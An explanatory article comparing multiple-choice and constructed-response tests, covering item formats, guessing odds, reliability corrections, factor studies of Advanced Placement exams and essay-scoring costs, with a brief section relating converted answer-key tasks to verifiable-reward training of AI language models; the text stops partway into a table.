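# Multiple-choice versus constructed-response testing in education, and what it suggests about training AI on checkable tasks

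## How do multiple-choice and constructed-response tests differ?

Educational tests use two basic kinds of item, the testers' word for a question or other task. In a selected-response item, the test-taker chooses among answers that the test's author has written. Multiple choice is the main type, and others include true/false and matching. In a constructed-response item, the test-taker produces the answer, which may be a word, a number, a page of argument or a chemistry experiment. Large testing programmes in the United States have relied on multiple choice for about a century, largely because a clerk or a machine can score it. Teachers and psychologists have argued for about as long over what the format leaves out.

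### One question in three forms

A science teacher who wants to know whether a class understands density could set any of these:

- Why does ice float on water? (a) Ice is colder than water. (b) Ice is less dense than water. (c) Ice is harder than water. (d) Ice has a smoother surface than water.
- Why does ice float on water? Answer in one sentence.
- Explain why ice floats on water, and what would happen to the fish in a lake over a cold winter if ice sank.

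In the multiple-choice version, the opening question is called the stem and the three wrong options are called distractors. A pupil can get it right by remembering how density works and looking for the matching option, or by crossing out options that seem silly. The scorer compares one letter with an answer key and doesn't need to know any physics.

The short-answer version has no options to recognise, so the pupil has to recall the idea and put it into words. The scorer needs a list of acceptable answers and a rule for whether to accept "because it's lighter", which many pupils will write. In the essay, the pupil must also connect several ideas (water expands as it freezes, a floating layer of ice insulates the water below) and order them sensibly. The scorer uses a rubric, a written description of what earns how many points, but two careful scorers may still disagree. Scoring that requires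 judgement takes more time and money than scoring with a multiple-choice key.

### From choosing to performing

Many test formats fall between multiple choice and the essay, and some are less constrained than the essay. Randy Bennett, a researcher at the American Educational Testing Service (ETS), did much of the work of sorting them. *Toward a Framework for Constructed-Response Items* (Bennett, Ward and colleagues, 1990) orders the formats by how tightly they constrain the answer. For that paper, 27 test developers sorted 46 items into the categories. For the median item, two disagreed with the intended category, so the scheme made sense to professional test developers. *On the Meanings of Constructed Response* (Bennett, 1991) uses "constructed response" for a family of formats ranging from slight adaptations of multiple choice to "authentic" assessment tasks.

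In *Computer-Based Assessment in E-Learning*, Scalise and Gifford (2006) reproduce a later version of Bennett's scheme, which has six formats. Their own scheme adds substitution and correction as a seventh. The examples below are theirs, lightly simplified.

| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Pick the least reactive chemical from a short list |
| Selection and identification | Mark every symptom on a list that belongs to a given disease |
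| Reordering | Put the steps of a calculation in the right order |
| Substitution and correction | Adjust the bars of a graph until they fit the data |
| Completion | Supply the missing coordinate of a point on a line |
| Construction | Draw a concept map, or write an essay |
| Presentation or portfolio | Carry out an experiment, give an interview, complete a project |

The two formats overlap in places. In a cloze passage, which Scalise and Gifford classify as completion, the reader fills gaps in a text but may pick the missing words from a list. An answer that is a single number can also take a lot of reasoning to reach. Scalise and Gifford dispute an older assumption that numerical answers suit only simple tasks, and they note that classroom teachers often have students show their working too, partly to discourage guessing.

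Ease of scoring doesn't exactly follow the order from multiple-choice to constructed-response either. Bennett and colleagues had test developers score four sets of answers, with 40 examinees and four scorers per set. The scorers agreed most on items where examinees chose from a long list and least on reordering items, which are close to the multiple-choice end. Partial credit may be the reason, since scorers have to decide how much credit to give a sequence with two steps swapped.

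### What a score is supposed to reflect

A driving examiner watches someone drive for half an hour to judge whether that person will drive safely for years. The ability to drive safely is the construct, which means the knowledge or ability that the tester wants the score to reflect. Nobody can observe all of that ability, so the examiner has to infer it from a sample of the person's driving.

Reliability and validity describe how good the inference is. Reliability is consistency. A bathroom scale that shows 70, 74 and 67 kilograms within a minute is unreliable. Validity is how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score. A scale that shows 75 kilograms every time for a person who weighs 70 is reliable, but its reading is wrong. Even an accurate scale would give poor evidence of physical fitness. The same test can therefore be valid for one use and not for another.

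The basic model of test theory writes a person's score as a sum:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average that the person would get over a very large number of equivalent sittings, without learning or tiring in between. The error is whatever pushes one sitting above or below that average, such as a headache, a lucky guess or a lenient marker. If errors are unrelated to true scores, the variances add up as well, and reliability is the share that comes from true scores:

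reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

Suppose the observed scores in a class have a variance of 100, of which 20 is error. The reliability is then 80/100, or 0.8. The typical error is the square root of 20, about 4.5 points, so a student with a true score of 60 will quite often score 56 or 64.

Despite its name, a "true score" is only a test taker's average result on this particular test, so it includes anything the test measures consistently, wanted or unwanted. A high reliability coefficient therefore cannot show that a test measures the construct it is meant to measure. *Educational Measurement* (2026), the handbook of the National Council on Measurement in Education, suggests that the field may rely on the coefficient as much because of history as because it is useful.

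One of the two ways a test can miss its construct is construct underrepresentation, where it leaves out part of the ability it is meant to measure. A driving exam that consisted only of a written test on road signs would have this problem. Test makers once tried to measure writing with a passage that offered alternative wordings within each line, but choosing between wordings is only a small part of writing. Scalise and Gifford, citing the measurement researcher Thomas Haladyna, report that the format was cheap to score but measured writing poorly.

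A test can also go wrong when its scores depend on things it isn't meant to measure. A mathematics problem written in difficult English ranks pupils partly by how well they read. *Reliability and Validity of PIRLS and TIMSS* (Schult and Sparfeldt, 2016) cites a textbook comparison that lists reading ability and guessing as the likely distortions in selected-response tests, and writing ability and bluffing in constructed-response tests. A fluent writer who knows little can gain points on an essay that they would lose on a multiple-choice test.

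Some failures of multiple-choice tests come from the answer key, which allows only one answer even when others can be justified. A commentary in Education Week retells a letter that T. C. Batty sent to The Times of London in 1959. His nine-year-old son's school entrance examination had asked for the odd one out among cricket, football, billiards and hockey. Batty chose billiards, the only indoor game. A colleague chose football, because players do not strike the ball with an implement, and a neighbour chose cricket, because in the other games the ball goes into a net. The son chose hockey, as the only girls' game. A scorer with a key would have marked three of the four wrong without learning that each had a reason. The same commentary offers a constructed-response problem. Half the students from James's school get into the public university and half into the private college, and James concludes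 that one or the other is sure to take him. The pupil has to explain, with a diagram, why James may be mistaken, and the scorer reads that explanation.

### What blind guessing earns

Of all the irrelevant influences, guessing is the easiest to put a number on. Take a test of 10 items with *k* options each, one of them correct, and a test-taker who picks at random. The expected score is 10/*k*. The chance of getting exactly *r* items right follows the binomial formula:

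P(*r*) = C(10, *r*) × (1/*k*)^*r* × (1 − 1/*k*)^(10 − *r*)

C(10, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* items out of 10. With a pass mark of six, the chance of passing is the sum of P(6) through P(10). The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a student who knows four of the answers and guesses the other six.

| Options per item | Expected score, blind guesser | Chance of passing, blind guesser | Chance of passing, student who knows four |
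|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 37.7% | 89.1% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.0% | 46.6% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.015% | 11.4% |

More than a third of blind guessers would pass a 10-item true/false test with a pass mark of 6. With four options per item, about one in 50 would pass, and with ten options, about one in 6,800. Lengthening the true/false test to 50 items, with a pass mark of 30, also lowers a blind guesser's chance of passing, to about 10%.

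The last column probably matters more in practice, because students who know nothing are rare. A student who knows 40% of the material has close to an even chance of reaching the 60% mark on a four-option test. Students who can rule out two wrong options also have a 50% chance of guessing a four-option item correctly, so having four options protects against guessing less than it appears to. Haladyna made a similar objection to "complex" multiple choice, in which the options are combinations such as "A and C only". According to Scalise and Gifford, the objection was that students with good test-taking skills use what they know about one statement to rule out several combinations at once.

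Some examiners penalize wrong answers by scoring the number right minus the number wrong divided by (*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of options per question. On the four-option test, the average blind guesser then gets 2.5 − 7.5/3 = 0. The penalty corrects the average, but lucky guessers still score higher than unlucky ones. Scalise and Gifford cite a warning from the test-writing author Steven Osterlind that little research supports the claim that switching to short answers solves the guessing problem, partly because examinees seldom guess blindly in the first place.

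### How multiple choice took over American testing

Written school examinations in the United States are some 70 years older than multiple choice. *Lessons From the Past* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1992), a chapter in a report on school testing by the research office of the US Congress, traces the first of them to Massachusetts in the 1840s, when Horace Mann was the state's education secretary. Rote learning was already a problem then, even though pupils wrote out their answers. Samuel Gridley Howe, an ally of Mann, found that they could give the date of the embargo but could not explain what it did.

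Frederick J. Kelly developed the first educational test in the multiple-choice format in 1915, though Arthur Otis is also credited with inventing the format. It came into large-scale use during the First World War, when psychologists working for the US Army, including Otis, put together a group intelligence test in less than a month and gave it to just under 2 million men. Clerks scored the sheets by laying stencils over them. The results helped decide who went to the trenches and who went to an office, although the evidence for their validity was mixed, and the Army eventually dropped the programme in peacetime. Schools were more enthusiastic about multiple choice. The College Board first gave its Scholastic Aptitude Test to college applicants in 1926, and by 1930, according to *Lessons From the Past*, the format was firmly established in schools, despite protests from critics who said that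 it encouraged memorisation and guessing.

In 1931, Reynold Johnson, a high school teacher in Michigan, worked out how a machine could score answer sheets by sensing pencil marks, which conduct electricity, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Reynold (Rey) B. Johnson*. IBM hired him in 1934 to turn the idea into a product. The resulting IBM 805 took sheets with 750 answer positions, enough for 150 five-choice questions. According to the IT History Society, each pencil mark let one unit of current through a contact, and a scoring key divided the contacts into "rights" and "wrongs", so the total current in each group corresponded to the number of marks. *A Review of Automatically Scorable Constructed-Response Item Types for Large-Scale Assessment* (Bennett and Martinez, 1992) credits automated scanning with the spread of multiple choice. The dates suggest its role was a little smaller,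 since clerks with stencils had already established the format before the first machine was on sale. The machines made it possible to test on a much larger scale.

In the 1950s the University of Iowa's testing programme built an optical scanner, and by one estimate 100 million commercially published tests were given in 1961, just under three for every schoolchild. *Lessons From the Past* does not attribute the demand to the scanner alone. Much of the later demand came from governments that wanted evidence about schools. The Elementary and Secondary Education Act of 1965 brought federal money and more standardised tests to show what the money had achieved. Minimum-competency tests, which had direct consequences for students, followed in the 1970s, and *Increasing Reliance on Testing Spurs Congressional Review* (Ranbom, 1985) found that states were expanding the tests that pupils had to take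 for promotion and graduation. The case for multiple-choice tests had changed little by 2009. *Constructed-Response Test Questions* (Livingston, 2009), an article in the ETS series R&D Connections, explains that students can answer many questions in a short time, that the questions can cover a broad range of content, which makes a score depend less on which questions happen to be chosen, and that a machine can do the scoring.

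### A similar choice in training AI

Developers of AI language models face a similar choice in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts a task many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the model more likely to give answers that pass. The program might compare the answer with a known number or run code that the model wrote. This works only for tasks that a program can check, and no simple program can tell a good essay from a mediocre one. Developers therefore sometimes rewrite an open-ended task as a converted proxy task, which has an answer key. For example, the model might have to pick the best of four paragraphs instead of writing one. Researchers have begun to test whether a model that practises picking paragraphs also gets better at writing them.

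## Do the two formats measure the same ability?

If a multiple-choice test and an essay ranked students in the same order, schools would have little reason to pay people to read essays. Researchers have compared the rankings from the two formats since at least the 1970s. When the same question is used in both formats, the rankings agree almost perfectly once researchers allow for measurement error. They agree less well when students must write something that a list of options can't easily reproduce, such as a literary essay or as many explanations of a surprising result as they can think of.

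### Correcting for unreliable scores

The simplest check is to give the same students a test in each format and correlate the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means that one set predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't help at all. But measurement error lowers the correlation even when both tests measure the same ability. For example, a lucky guess on the multiple-choice test is unrelated to harsh marking on the essay, so both make the scores match less closely.

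To remove this effect, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected correlation = r_xy / √(r_xx × r_yy)

Here r_xy is the observed correlation between tests x and y, and r_xx and r_yy are their reliabilities. The formula treats each observed score as a true score plus error. If the errors on the two tests are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they increase the spread of each set of scores without changing how much the two sets vary together. The observed correlation then equals √(r_xx × r_yy) times the correlation between the true scores, so dividing by √(r_xx × r_yy) gives the true-score correlation.

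Suppose a multiple-choice section has a reliability of 0.90, an essay section has a reliability of 0.60, and their scores correlate at 0.72. Two tests with these reliabilities would correlate at only about 0.735, or √(0.90 × 0.60), even if they measured exactly the same thing. Dividing 0.72 by 0.735 gives a correlation of 0.98 after correcting for unreliability, so measurement error can explain nearly all of the apparent disagreement between the sections.

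The correction depends on accurate reliability estimates. With an essay reliability of 0.70, the same data would give 0.91, and with 0.50 they would give 1.07, which is impossible for a true correlation. Real data can also produce impossible values. Bleske-Rechek, Zeug and Webb (2007), in *Discrepant performance on multiple-choice and short answer assessments*, compared the two formats on exams in three university psychology courses. In the introductory course, students' multiple-choice and short-answer averages correlated at 0.68, with reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.46, which gives a corrected correlation of 1.16. The short-answer scores contained a lot of error. Those from the second exam correlated at 0.59 with the first exam's multiple-choice scores but at only 0.29 with its short-answer scores.

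Hollingworth, Beard and Proctor (2007), in *An Investigation of Item Type in a Standards-Based Assessment*, cite research that found the same pattern on the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high school students take to earn college credit. The multiple-choice part correlated more highly with the written part than the written part did with itself. A corrected correlation close to 1 is therefore somewhat suspect when the written test has only a few questions.

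Correlations also ignore difficulty. If every student scored exactly ten points lower on the written version of a test, the correlation between the two versions would still be 1. Written versions do tend to be harder, but a harder test can still measure the same ability. Behuniak and colleagues compared stem-equivalent mathematics items (the same question with and without options). Students found the written versions harder, but the two versions separated strong from weak students about equally well.

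### One ability or several?

When each student answers many items, researchers usually use factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying abilities, called factors, that would explain why students who do well on some items also do well on others. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers propose a model in advance and check how closely it reproduces the correlations in the data.

A one-factor model assumes that a single ability, such as knowledge of chemistry, underlies performance on every item, whatever its format. If so, among students who know chemistry equally well, those who do well on one written question should be no more likely than the others to do well on the next.

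In a two-factor model, each format measures its own ability, and the two abilities can correlate. This model can't fit the data worse than the one-factor model, which is the special case where the correlation is 1. Researchers therefore ask whether it fits better by enough to justify the added complexity, and how high the correlation is. If the two factors correlate at 0.95, most students will rank about the same whichever one a test measures.

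A bifactor model assumes that all the items draw on one general ability and that each format also draws on a specific ability, uncorrelated with the general one. A written chemistry answer would then depend on knowing chemistry and on whatever else written answers require, such as setting out an argument in order. The model is useful here because it separates what only the written items measure from what both formats measure.

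### Where the formats agree

In an early experiment, reported in *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests*, Traub and Fisher (1977) gave 199 eighth-graders 12 tests. The tests presented two sets of mathematical reasoning items and two sets of verbal comprehension items in three formats each: constructed response, ordinary multiple choice, and Coombs multiple choice, in which students cross out the options they believe are wrong. Traub and Fisher then tested whether the formats measured the same thing, apart from differences in error and score scale. They found no evidence against equivalence in mathematics, but in verbal comprehension the constructed-response version differed from both multiple-choice versions.

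If producing an answer required a general skill of its own, that skill should have appeared in both subjects. Traub and Fisher looked for it with a factor analysis and found five factors. The two major ones were mathematical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and only one of the other three corresponded even weakly to a format. But with 199 students, they could easily have missed a small difference in mathematics.

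The verbal result is also less general than it looks. *A Comparison of Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Forms of Verbal Aptitude Tests* (Ward, 1982) tested three types of verbal item in one multiple-choice format and three formats that required students to produce the answer. For antonyms and sentence completion, the format did not affect the pattern of correlations. Only an analogies test that asked for several answers showed a different pattern, which Ward thought time pressure might explain.

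Bennett, Rock and Wang (1991), in *Equivalence of Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Items*, fitted one-factor and two-factor models to the AP Computer Science exam. They split the students at random into two halves, and in each half a single factor gave the most economical account of the data, even though writing a solution feels quite unlike picking one. They suggested two possible explanations, that both formats call on some of the same mental processes or that a one-year course gives students little opportunity to develop one skill without the other. If the second explanation is right, the result partly reflects how these students learned and might not hold for students who learned differently.

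Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993), in *How Unidimensional Are Tests Comprising Both Multiple-Choice and Free-Response Items?*, concluded that the written sections of the AP Computer Science and Chemistry exams mostly measure the same proficiency as the multiple-choice sections. Schult and Sparfeldt, in their review, list this study among the evidence for one factor, while Wang, Drasgow and Liu (2016), in *Classification Accuracy of Mixed Format Tests*, cite it as evidence that the tests measure more than one thing. Both readings are fair, since sections that mostly measure the same proficiency can still differ by a small extra factor.

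More recent factor studies found similar results. Schult and Sparfeldt report that when two factors fit better than one, the factors still correlated highly, between 0.74 and 0.94 in one study and 0.94 or more in another. They also summarize a 2003 synthesis by the measurement researcher Michael Rodriguez that helps explain why the correlations vary. The average correlation between formats was particularly high, close to 1, when the items shared a stem. Two experiments from 2011 randomized the format while keeping the stems constant, one with language items and the other with an economics syllabus. The researchers in both concluded that they didn't need a separate model for each format.

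### Ten Advanced Placement exams

Wang and colleagues offer the clearest evidence that whether the two formats measure the same ability depends on the subject. They used ten AP exams from six subjects, most with data from 20,000 students. Tasks within a single AP exam can differ greatly. On the 2006 US History exam, for example, students received letters, essays and a table of women's occupations, and had to discuss how ideals of American womanhood had changed between the Revolution and the Civil War. They also had to answer a multiple-choice question about what the Supreme Court had upheld in *Korematsu v. United States*.

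The researchers fitted a bifactor model to each exam and used it to simulate 10,000 students with known abilities. Each simulated student answered 55 multiple-choice items and three written ones. The researchers then estimated each student's score with a one-factor model and with a bifactor model, and checked how often each estimate led to the right AP grade from 1 to 5. If the written items measured nothing extra, the one-factor model should do just as well. The table shows one exam per subject.

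| AP exam | Corrected correlation between formats | Right grade, one-factor model | Right grade, bifactor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Literature 2009 | 0.77 | 63.0% | 67.2% |
| English Language 2009 | 0.81 | 63.6% | 67.6% |
| World History 2009 | 0.89 | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| US History 2010 | 0.91 | 69.3% | 70.2% |
| European History 2009 | 0.92 | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| Physics B 2008 | 0.96 | 76.7% | 77.1% |

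The two sections are close to interchangeable in physics but not in English Literature. Squaring the correlation between true scores on the two sections gives a shared variance of about 92% in physics and about 59% in English Literature.

On all ten exams, ignoring the distinctive features of the written items lowered grading accuracy by less than five percentage points, which Wang and colleagues found surprising. They add that if 300,000 students took the English Literature exam, the largest difference they found, 4.65 points, would still mean that accounting for those features gave about 14,000 more students the right grade.

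The small loss is weaker evidence of equivalence than it seems, because the multiple-choice items carried about two-thirds of the available points in the simulation. Even a student who wrote unusually well could raise the total only by a limited amount. Wang and colleagues expected a larger difference on an exam with more written items. The correlations in the second column are better evidence than the grades of whether the formats measure the same ability.

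### Where the formats come apart

Most of the studies above compared exam sections in which the written question had a fairly definite right answer, or at least a rubric based on course content. Carlson, Frederiksen and Ward, three ETS researchers, studied a task with many acceptable answers. Their test, Formulating Hypotheses, had a free-response form and a machine-scorable form. An item might state that road deaths fell in a town the year after it removed half its traffic lights, and ask for possible explanations. Students taking the free-response form have to think of the explanations themselves, while a machine-scorable form can give them a list to choose from.

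*Construct Validity of Free-Response and Machine Scorable Versions of a Test* (Carlson, Frederiksen and Ward, 1978) describes a study in which 172 college seniors majoring in psychology answered six free-response items and then eight machine-scorable ones. The researchers scored the quality and number of each student's hypotheses, and how many were unusual. They also tested the students on eight cognitive abilities and three personality traits, and obtained their scores on the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), an admissions test for graduate school. They later published the work as a journal article, *Construct Validity of Free-Response and Machine-Scorable Forms of a Test* (Ward, Frederiksen and Carlson, 1980).

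Even after correction for unreliability, the two forms correlated too weakly to be treated as parallel, and the correlations were particularly low for the number of hypotheses. The quality scores from both forms were related to reasoning, cognitive flexibility and knowledge of psychology, much as GRE scores were. But only the number of hypotheses on the free-response form was related to divergent production, the ability to produce many different ideas. Carlson and colleagues concluded that the machine-scorable form would give admissions officers little information beyond the GRE, while the free-response form would add something new.

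It makes sense that the forms differed most in the number of ideas. A student choosing from a list doesn't have to come up with the ideas on it, and coming up with ideas is what divergent production means. The forms differed less in the quality scores, presumably because students have to judge hypotheses in both.

The study has some weaknesses. All the students took the free-response items first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the second set. The students were also a fairly narrow group, all psychology majors who said they planned to go to graduate school. Some of what the free-response form added may also be unwelcome, because the number of hypotheses a student wrote was related to a personality factor labeled maladjustment, or anxiety. An admissions office looking for inventive scientists would presumably not want to select for anxiety as well.

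*The Real Test Bias* (Frederiksen, 1981) is mainly about how such tests affect teaching, but it also summarizes the evidence of the time on format. It reports that format makes little difference in tests of basic skills but does make a difference in complex tasks that involve problem solving. The later AP results fit this reasonably well, except in physics, where the problems are hardly basic but the two formats agree closely.

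Economics has produced some of the sharpest disagreement. According to Wang and colleagues, Becker and Johnston found little relationship between multiple-choice and essay scores in 1999, and concluded that the two formats "measure different dimensions of knowledge". Yet one of the randomized experiments above used an economics syllabus and found the formats interchangeable. The subject alone can't explain the different results. The experiment used the same question stems in both formats, whereas Becker and Johnston compared multiple-choice questions with essays.

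### Predicting how students do elsewhere

A correlation between formats can show that the written section measures something extra, but not whether that extra is useful. One way to find out is to compare how well each format predicts students' results elsewhere. Schult and Sparfeldt did this with German fourth-graders who had taken two international tests, PIRLS in reading and TIMSS in mathematics. Scores on both formats correlated at about 0.5 with school grades. The correlations differed by 0.01 in reading and by 0.02 in mathematics, where the multiple-choice correlation was higher.

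The two formats in PIRLS emphasized different parts of reading. Among the items on retrieving stated information, 19 were multiple choice and 12 were constructed response. Among those on interpreting and integrating ideas, 6 were multiple choice and 28 were constructed response. The constructed-response items therefore tested more of the harder kind of reading, yet they predicted school grades no better than the multiple-choice items did. But grades are a broad measure and may not depend much on the skills the constructed-response items were meant to capture.

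AP scores give a more mixed result. Schult and Sparfeldt cite a study by Bridgeman and Lewis that compared how well each section of the exams correlated with college grades. The multiple-choice section's correlation was higher by 0.06 to 0.09 in American History and Biology, but it had no advantage in European History or English Language.

Bleske-Rechek and colleagues examined what each format predicts when the other is held constant. They studied 100 students in General Psychology, 44 in Research Methods and 26 in Evolutionary Psychology, using partial correlations, which measure how closely two things go together among students who are equal on a third. In Research Methods, multiple-choice scores had a partial correlation of 0.60 with cumulative college grades when short-answer scores were held constant, while short-answer scores had one of only 0.09 when multiple-choice scores were held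 constant. For high school standing, the figures were 0.42 and −0.08. They concluded that instructors gain relatively little by adding short-answer items to a multiple-choice exam.

There are reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. The courses had mostly small classes and the same instructor, and each exam had at least 30 multiple-choice questions but only two short-answer questions, though these had several parts. In General Psychology the multiple-choice scores were also much more reliable, and a less reliable score will predict less even if it measures the same ability. Bleske-Rechek and colleagues reply that the reliabilities were similar in the other two courses, which is a good answer for those two. The comparison measures may also have favoured multiple choice. One was the ACT, itself a largely multiple-choice admissions test, and another was term grades, which included the grade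 for the psychology course, where most exam points came from multiple choice. Even so, short answers kept a statistically significant partial correlation of 0.29 with term grades in General Psychology, which Bleske-Rechek and colleagues do not mention in their summary.

Data from General Psychology exams count against a common belief among students that some people are simply bad at multiple choice. None of the 99 students scored at least 20 percentage points higher on short answers than on multiple choice in both exams, while 4 had a gap that large in the other direction both times. A student's gap between the formats on one exam did not predict the gap on the next, so most of the gaps were probably noise.

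Essays may measure a different ability. Bridgeman and Morgan, cited by Bleske-Rechek and colleagues, found that some students scored in the bottom third on multiple choice and the top third on essays. These students did as well in other college courses as students with the reverse pattern. A college that admitted people by multiple-choice scores alone would have wrongly turned away some of the students who did better on essays.

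### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what test writers put into the constructed-response items. Hollingworth and colleagues quote Rodriguez, who wrote in 2002 that the two formats measure the same cognitive behaviour "if we write them to do so."

When the two formats share a stem, their scores are likely to agree almost by design. An item writer can turn a question into multiple choice without changing its stem only if the answer is short enough to list among the options and definite enough to be the single right one. That works for "Why does ice float on water?" but not for "Write a story about a frozen lake", so comparisons of stem-equivalent items leave out tasks like the second. The near-perfect correlations are therefore good evidence about questions that convert cleanly into multiple choice, but not about other questions.

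Constructed-response items can also be so narrow that they lose most of their supposed advantage. Some short-answer questions in the psychology exams asked only for one word or a filled-in blank, though these carried few points. A test maker who finds that such items measure nothing new can conclude little from this about essays.

Hollingworth and colleagues tried to avoid this problem. They analysed tests taken by 3,918 Ohio students in grades 3 to 8, whose writers had resisted making open-ended items that could just as easily have been multiple choice. One third-grade item asked children to read a story and a factual text about squirrels and fill in a diagram comparing them. A statistical check for a second dimension found none in any grade in either reading or mathematics. But the researchers acknowledge that with about 20 items, the check had too little power to detect two abilities even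 if they correlated at only 0.7. The reliabilities of the separate sections ranged from 0.32 to 0.75, so the scores were too noisy for the study to settle the question either way.

Test developers also influence the answer when they choose items. As Schult and Sparfeldt point out, large assessments often aim to measure a single dimension, and their developers often drop items that fit poorly in trials. A written task that measured something different might look like a bad item and be dropped. Finding one factor in the finished test would then partly reflect how the developers chose the items.

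The two formats agree more closely in some subjects than in others because written tasks vary in how open they are. A physics problem usually has a correct solution, and a student who can find it will often recognize it among options too. A literary essay has no such solution, so the student must decide what to claim, find support in the text and put it in order. The AP correlations, which fall from 0.96 in physics to 0.77 in English Literature, are what we would expect if these extra demands caused the difference. The hypothesis test also fits this explanation, because students had to come up with ideas themselves instead of choosing from a list.

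Two formats can rank students the same way while their answers provide different information. In a study of fraction arithmetic that Hollingworth and colleagues cite, Birenbaum and Tatsuoka found no difference in the ability measured, but the written work revealed students' misconceptions. A teacher who sees that a pupil has added the numerators and then the denominators knows what to reteach, while a wrong multiple-choice answer may show only that the pupil made a mistake. Multiple-choice writers can recover some of this information by basing each wrong option on a known misconception, which other researchers have tried, particularly in science.

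### Girls, boys and test format

Even when scores on two formats correlate highly, groups can also differ in which format they do relatively better on. If the corrected correlation is 0.95, a student's standing still typically differs by about a third of a standard deviation between the formats. If girls more often do relatively better on the written format and boys on multiple choice, the gap between the sexes will depend on the mix of items.

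Bennett notes that constructed-response tests have in some cases reduced the disadvantage particular groups face in testing, especially women and girls. Hollingworth and colleagues cite research in which boys and girls responded differently to writing tasks, visual content, and questions that draw on knowledge from outside school. Whether a written test that narrows the gap is fairer depends on whether writing is part of the ability being tested, as it is in a history exam meant to assess argument but not in an arithmetic test.

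### What correlations can't show

All of these correlations describe students as their schools had taught them. AP students know that the exam will contain both formats, and their teachers have good reason to practise both. A correlation between two skills in such a group doesn't mean that training one will improve the other. A vocabulary quiz would probably rank people who learn French in the ordinary way much as a conversation would, because those who know more words have usually spoken more French. But someone who spent a month memorizing word lists could do very well on the quiz and still be unable to hold a conversation.

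Suppose a school spends a term drilling multiple-choice questions, and every pupil gains 15 points on the multiple-choice test and none on the essay. The correlation between the two tests would stay the same, but the 15 points would not reflect any improvement in writing. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that multiple-choice scores will remain a good measure of writing once teachers and students have a reason to raise them.

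## How much does a reliable constructed-response score cost?

An hour of testing fits perhaps 60 multiple-choice questions or two essays. A student who happened to revise one of the two essay topics the night before can get a very different mark, while one lucky question in 60 hardly matters. Testers can reduce the role of luck by setting more essays, and can work out how many they need with the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910.

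### Lengthening a test

If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long, with equally good questions, has a reliability of

*k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

Lengthening a test makes it more reliable because the variance of true scores grows faster than the variance of errors. When a test becomes *k* times as long, each student's true score becomes *k* times as large, so the variance of true scores grows by a factor of *k*². Errors on separate questions partly cancel, so their variance grows only by a factor of *k*. If the original test has a reliability of *r* and a total variance of 1, its true-score variance is *r* and its error variance is 1 − *r*. The longer test therefore has a reliability of *k*²*r* / (*k*²*r* + *k*(1 − *r*)), which simplifies to the Spearman-Brown formula, *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

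Suppose three essays take 90 minutes and give a reliability of 0.60. Six essays would give 0.75 and nine would give 0.82. Reaching 0.90 would take 18 essays, or nine hours of writing. If a reader spends five minutes on each essay, the reading time per student rises from 15 minutes for three essays to 90 minutes for 18. For 100,000 students, reading 18 essays each would take 150,000 hours.

These invented numbers are close to real ones. Powers and Brennan (2009), in *Multivariate Generalizability Analyses of Mixed-Format Advanced Placement Exams*, analysed samples of 20,000 students on an AP Biology exam and an AP World History exam. The multiple-choice sections mostly had reliabilities of about 0.9 or higher. A World History section with two written questions would have a reliability of only 0.48, on a measure suited to decisions about a fixed pass mark. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives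 0.58 for the three written questions on the actual exam, and about 20 questions for a reliability of 0.90. Powers and Brennan treated one written question as taking about as long as 50 multiple-choice questions, so 20 would take about as long as 1,000. The actual multiple-choice section had 70.

### The price on Advanced Placement exams

In *Combining Multiple-Choice and Constructed Response Test Scores*, Wainer and Thissen (1993) estimated that, for AP exams, a constructed-response test would need 4 to 40 times as much testing time to be as reliable as a multiple-choice test, and would cost far more. Matching a one-hour multiple-choice test would therefore take between half a working day and a full working week.

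The range is wide partly because the required length depends heavily on the written section's starting reliability. To reach a reliability of 0.90, a section that starts at 0.70 must become about four times as long, one that starts at 0.50 nine times as long, and one that starts at 0.20 must be 36 times as long.

Most AP exams combine the two formats, so a more practical question is what the written part adds to the multiple-choice score. Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer (1993) studied this for Chemistry and US History in *On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items*, using item response theory, which models how the chance of each answer depends on a student's ability. In these models, "information" is 1 divided by the square of the standard error of the ability estimate, and information from separate items adds up. If a multiple-choice section supplied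 9 units and an essay section 1 unit, for example, the essays would reduce the standard error only from 0.33 to 0.32.

Lukhele and colleagues found that the written sections added little information to the multiple-choice sections. Students could choose which written questions to answer, and a score based only on their choices provided almost as much information as a score based on what they wrote. If that result is right, examiners could have measured students' overall proficiency nearly as well without reading the answers.

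But "information" here means information about the ability in the model. If a model has a single ability and most of the evidence about it comes from multiple choice, whatever else an essay measures counts as noise. The comparison of testing times has a similar limitation, because it assumes that both formats measure the same thing. This is a fair assumption for AP Chemistry, where Thissen and colleagues found that the two sections mostly do. For English Literature, the corrected correlation was only 0.77, which suggests that the sections measure somewhat different things and makes comparing hours less meaningful. The calculation also leaves out any effect the exam has on what teachers teach and students practise.

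### Where the error comes from

The Spearman-Brown formula treats error as a single quantity, but to reduce error cheaply, a tester needs to know whether it comes from the essay topics, the markers or something else. Generalizability theory splits the error by source. *Reliability in educational measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) counts it among the three prominent theories of measurement.

Brennan's *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* explains the method with a science test that the California Assessment Program (CAP) ran in 1989–90. Students spent about 15 minutes at each of five stations. They found out which materials conduct electricity, classified leaves, identified a rock, measured properties of water, and tested lake water to discover why fish were dying. Three raters scored every written response from 0 to 4.

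Scores on such a test can vary because some students know more science, some tasks are harder and some raters are stricter. They can also vary because of interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, one student might do better with rocks than with leaves while a classmate does the reverse. Brennan gives the following variances for a single score (one student, one task, one rater).

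| Source of variation | What it means | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
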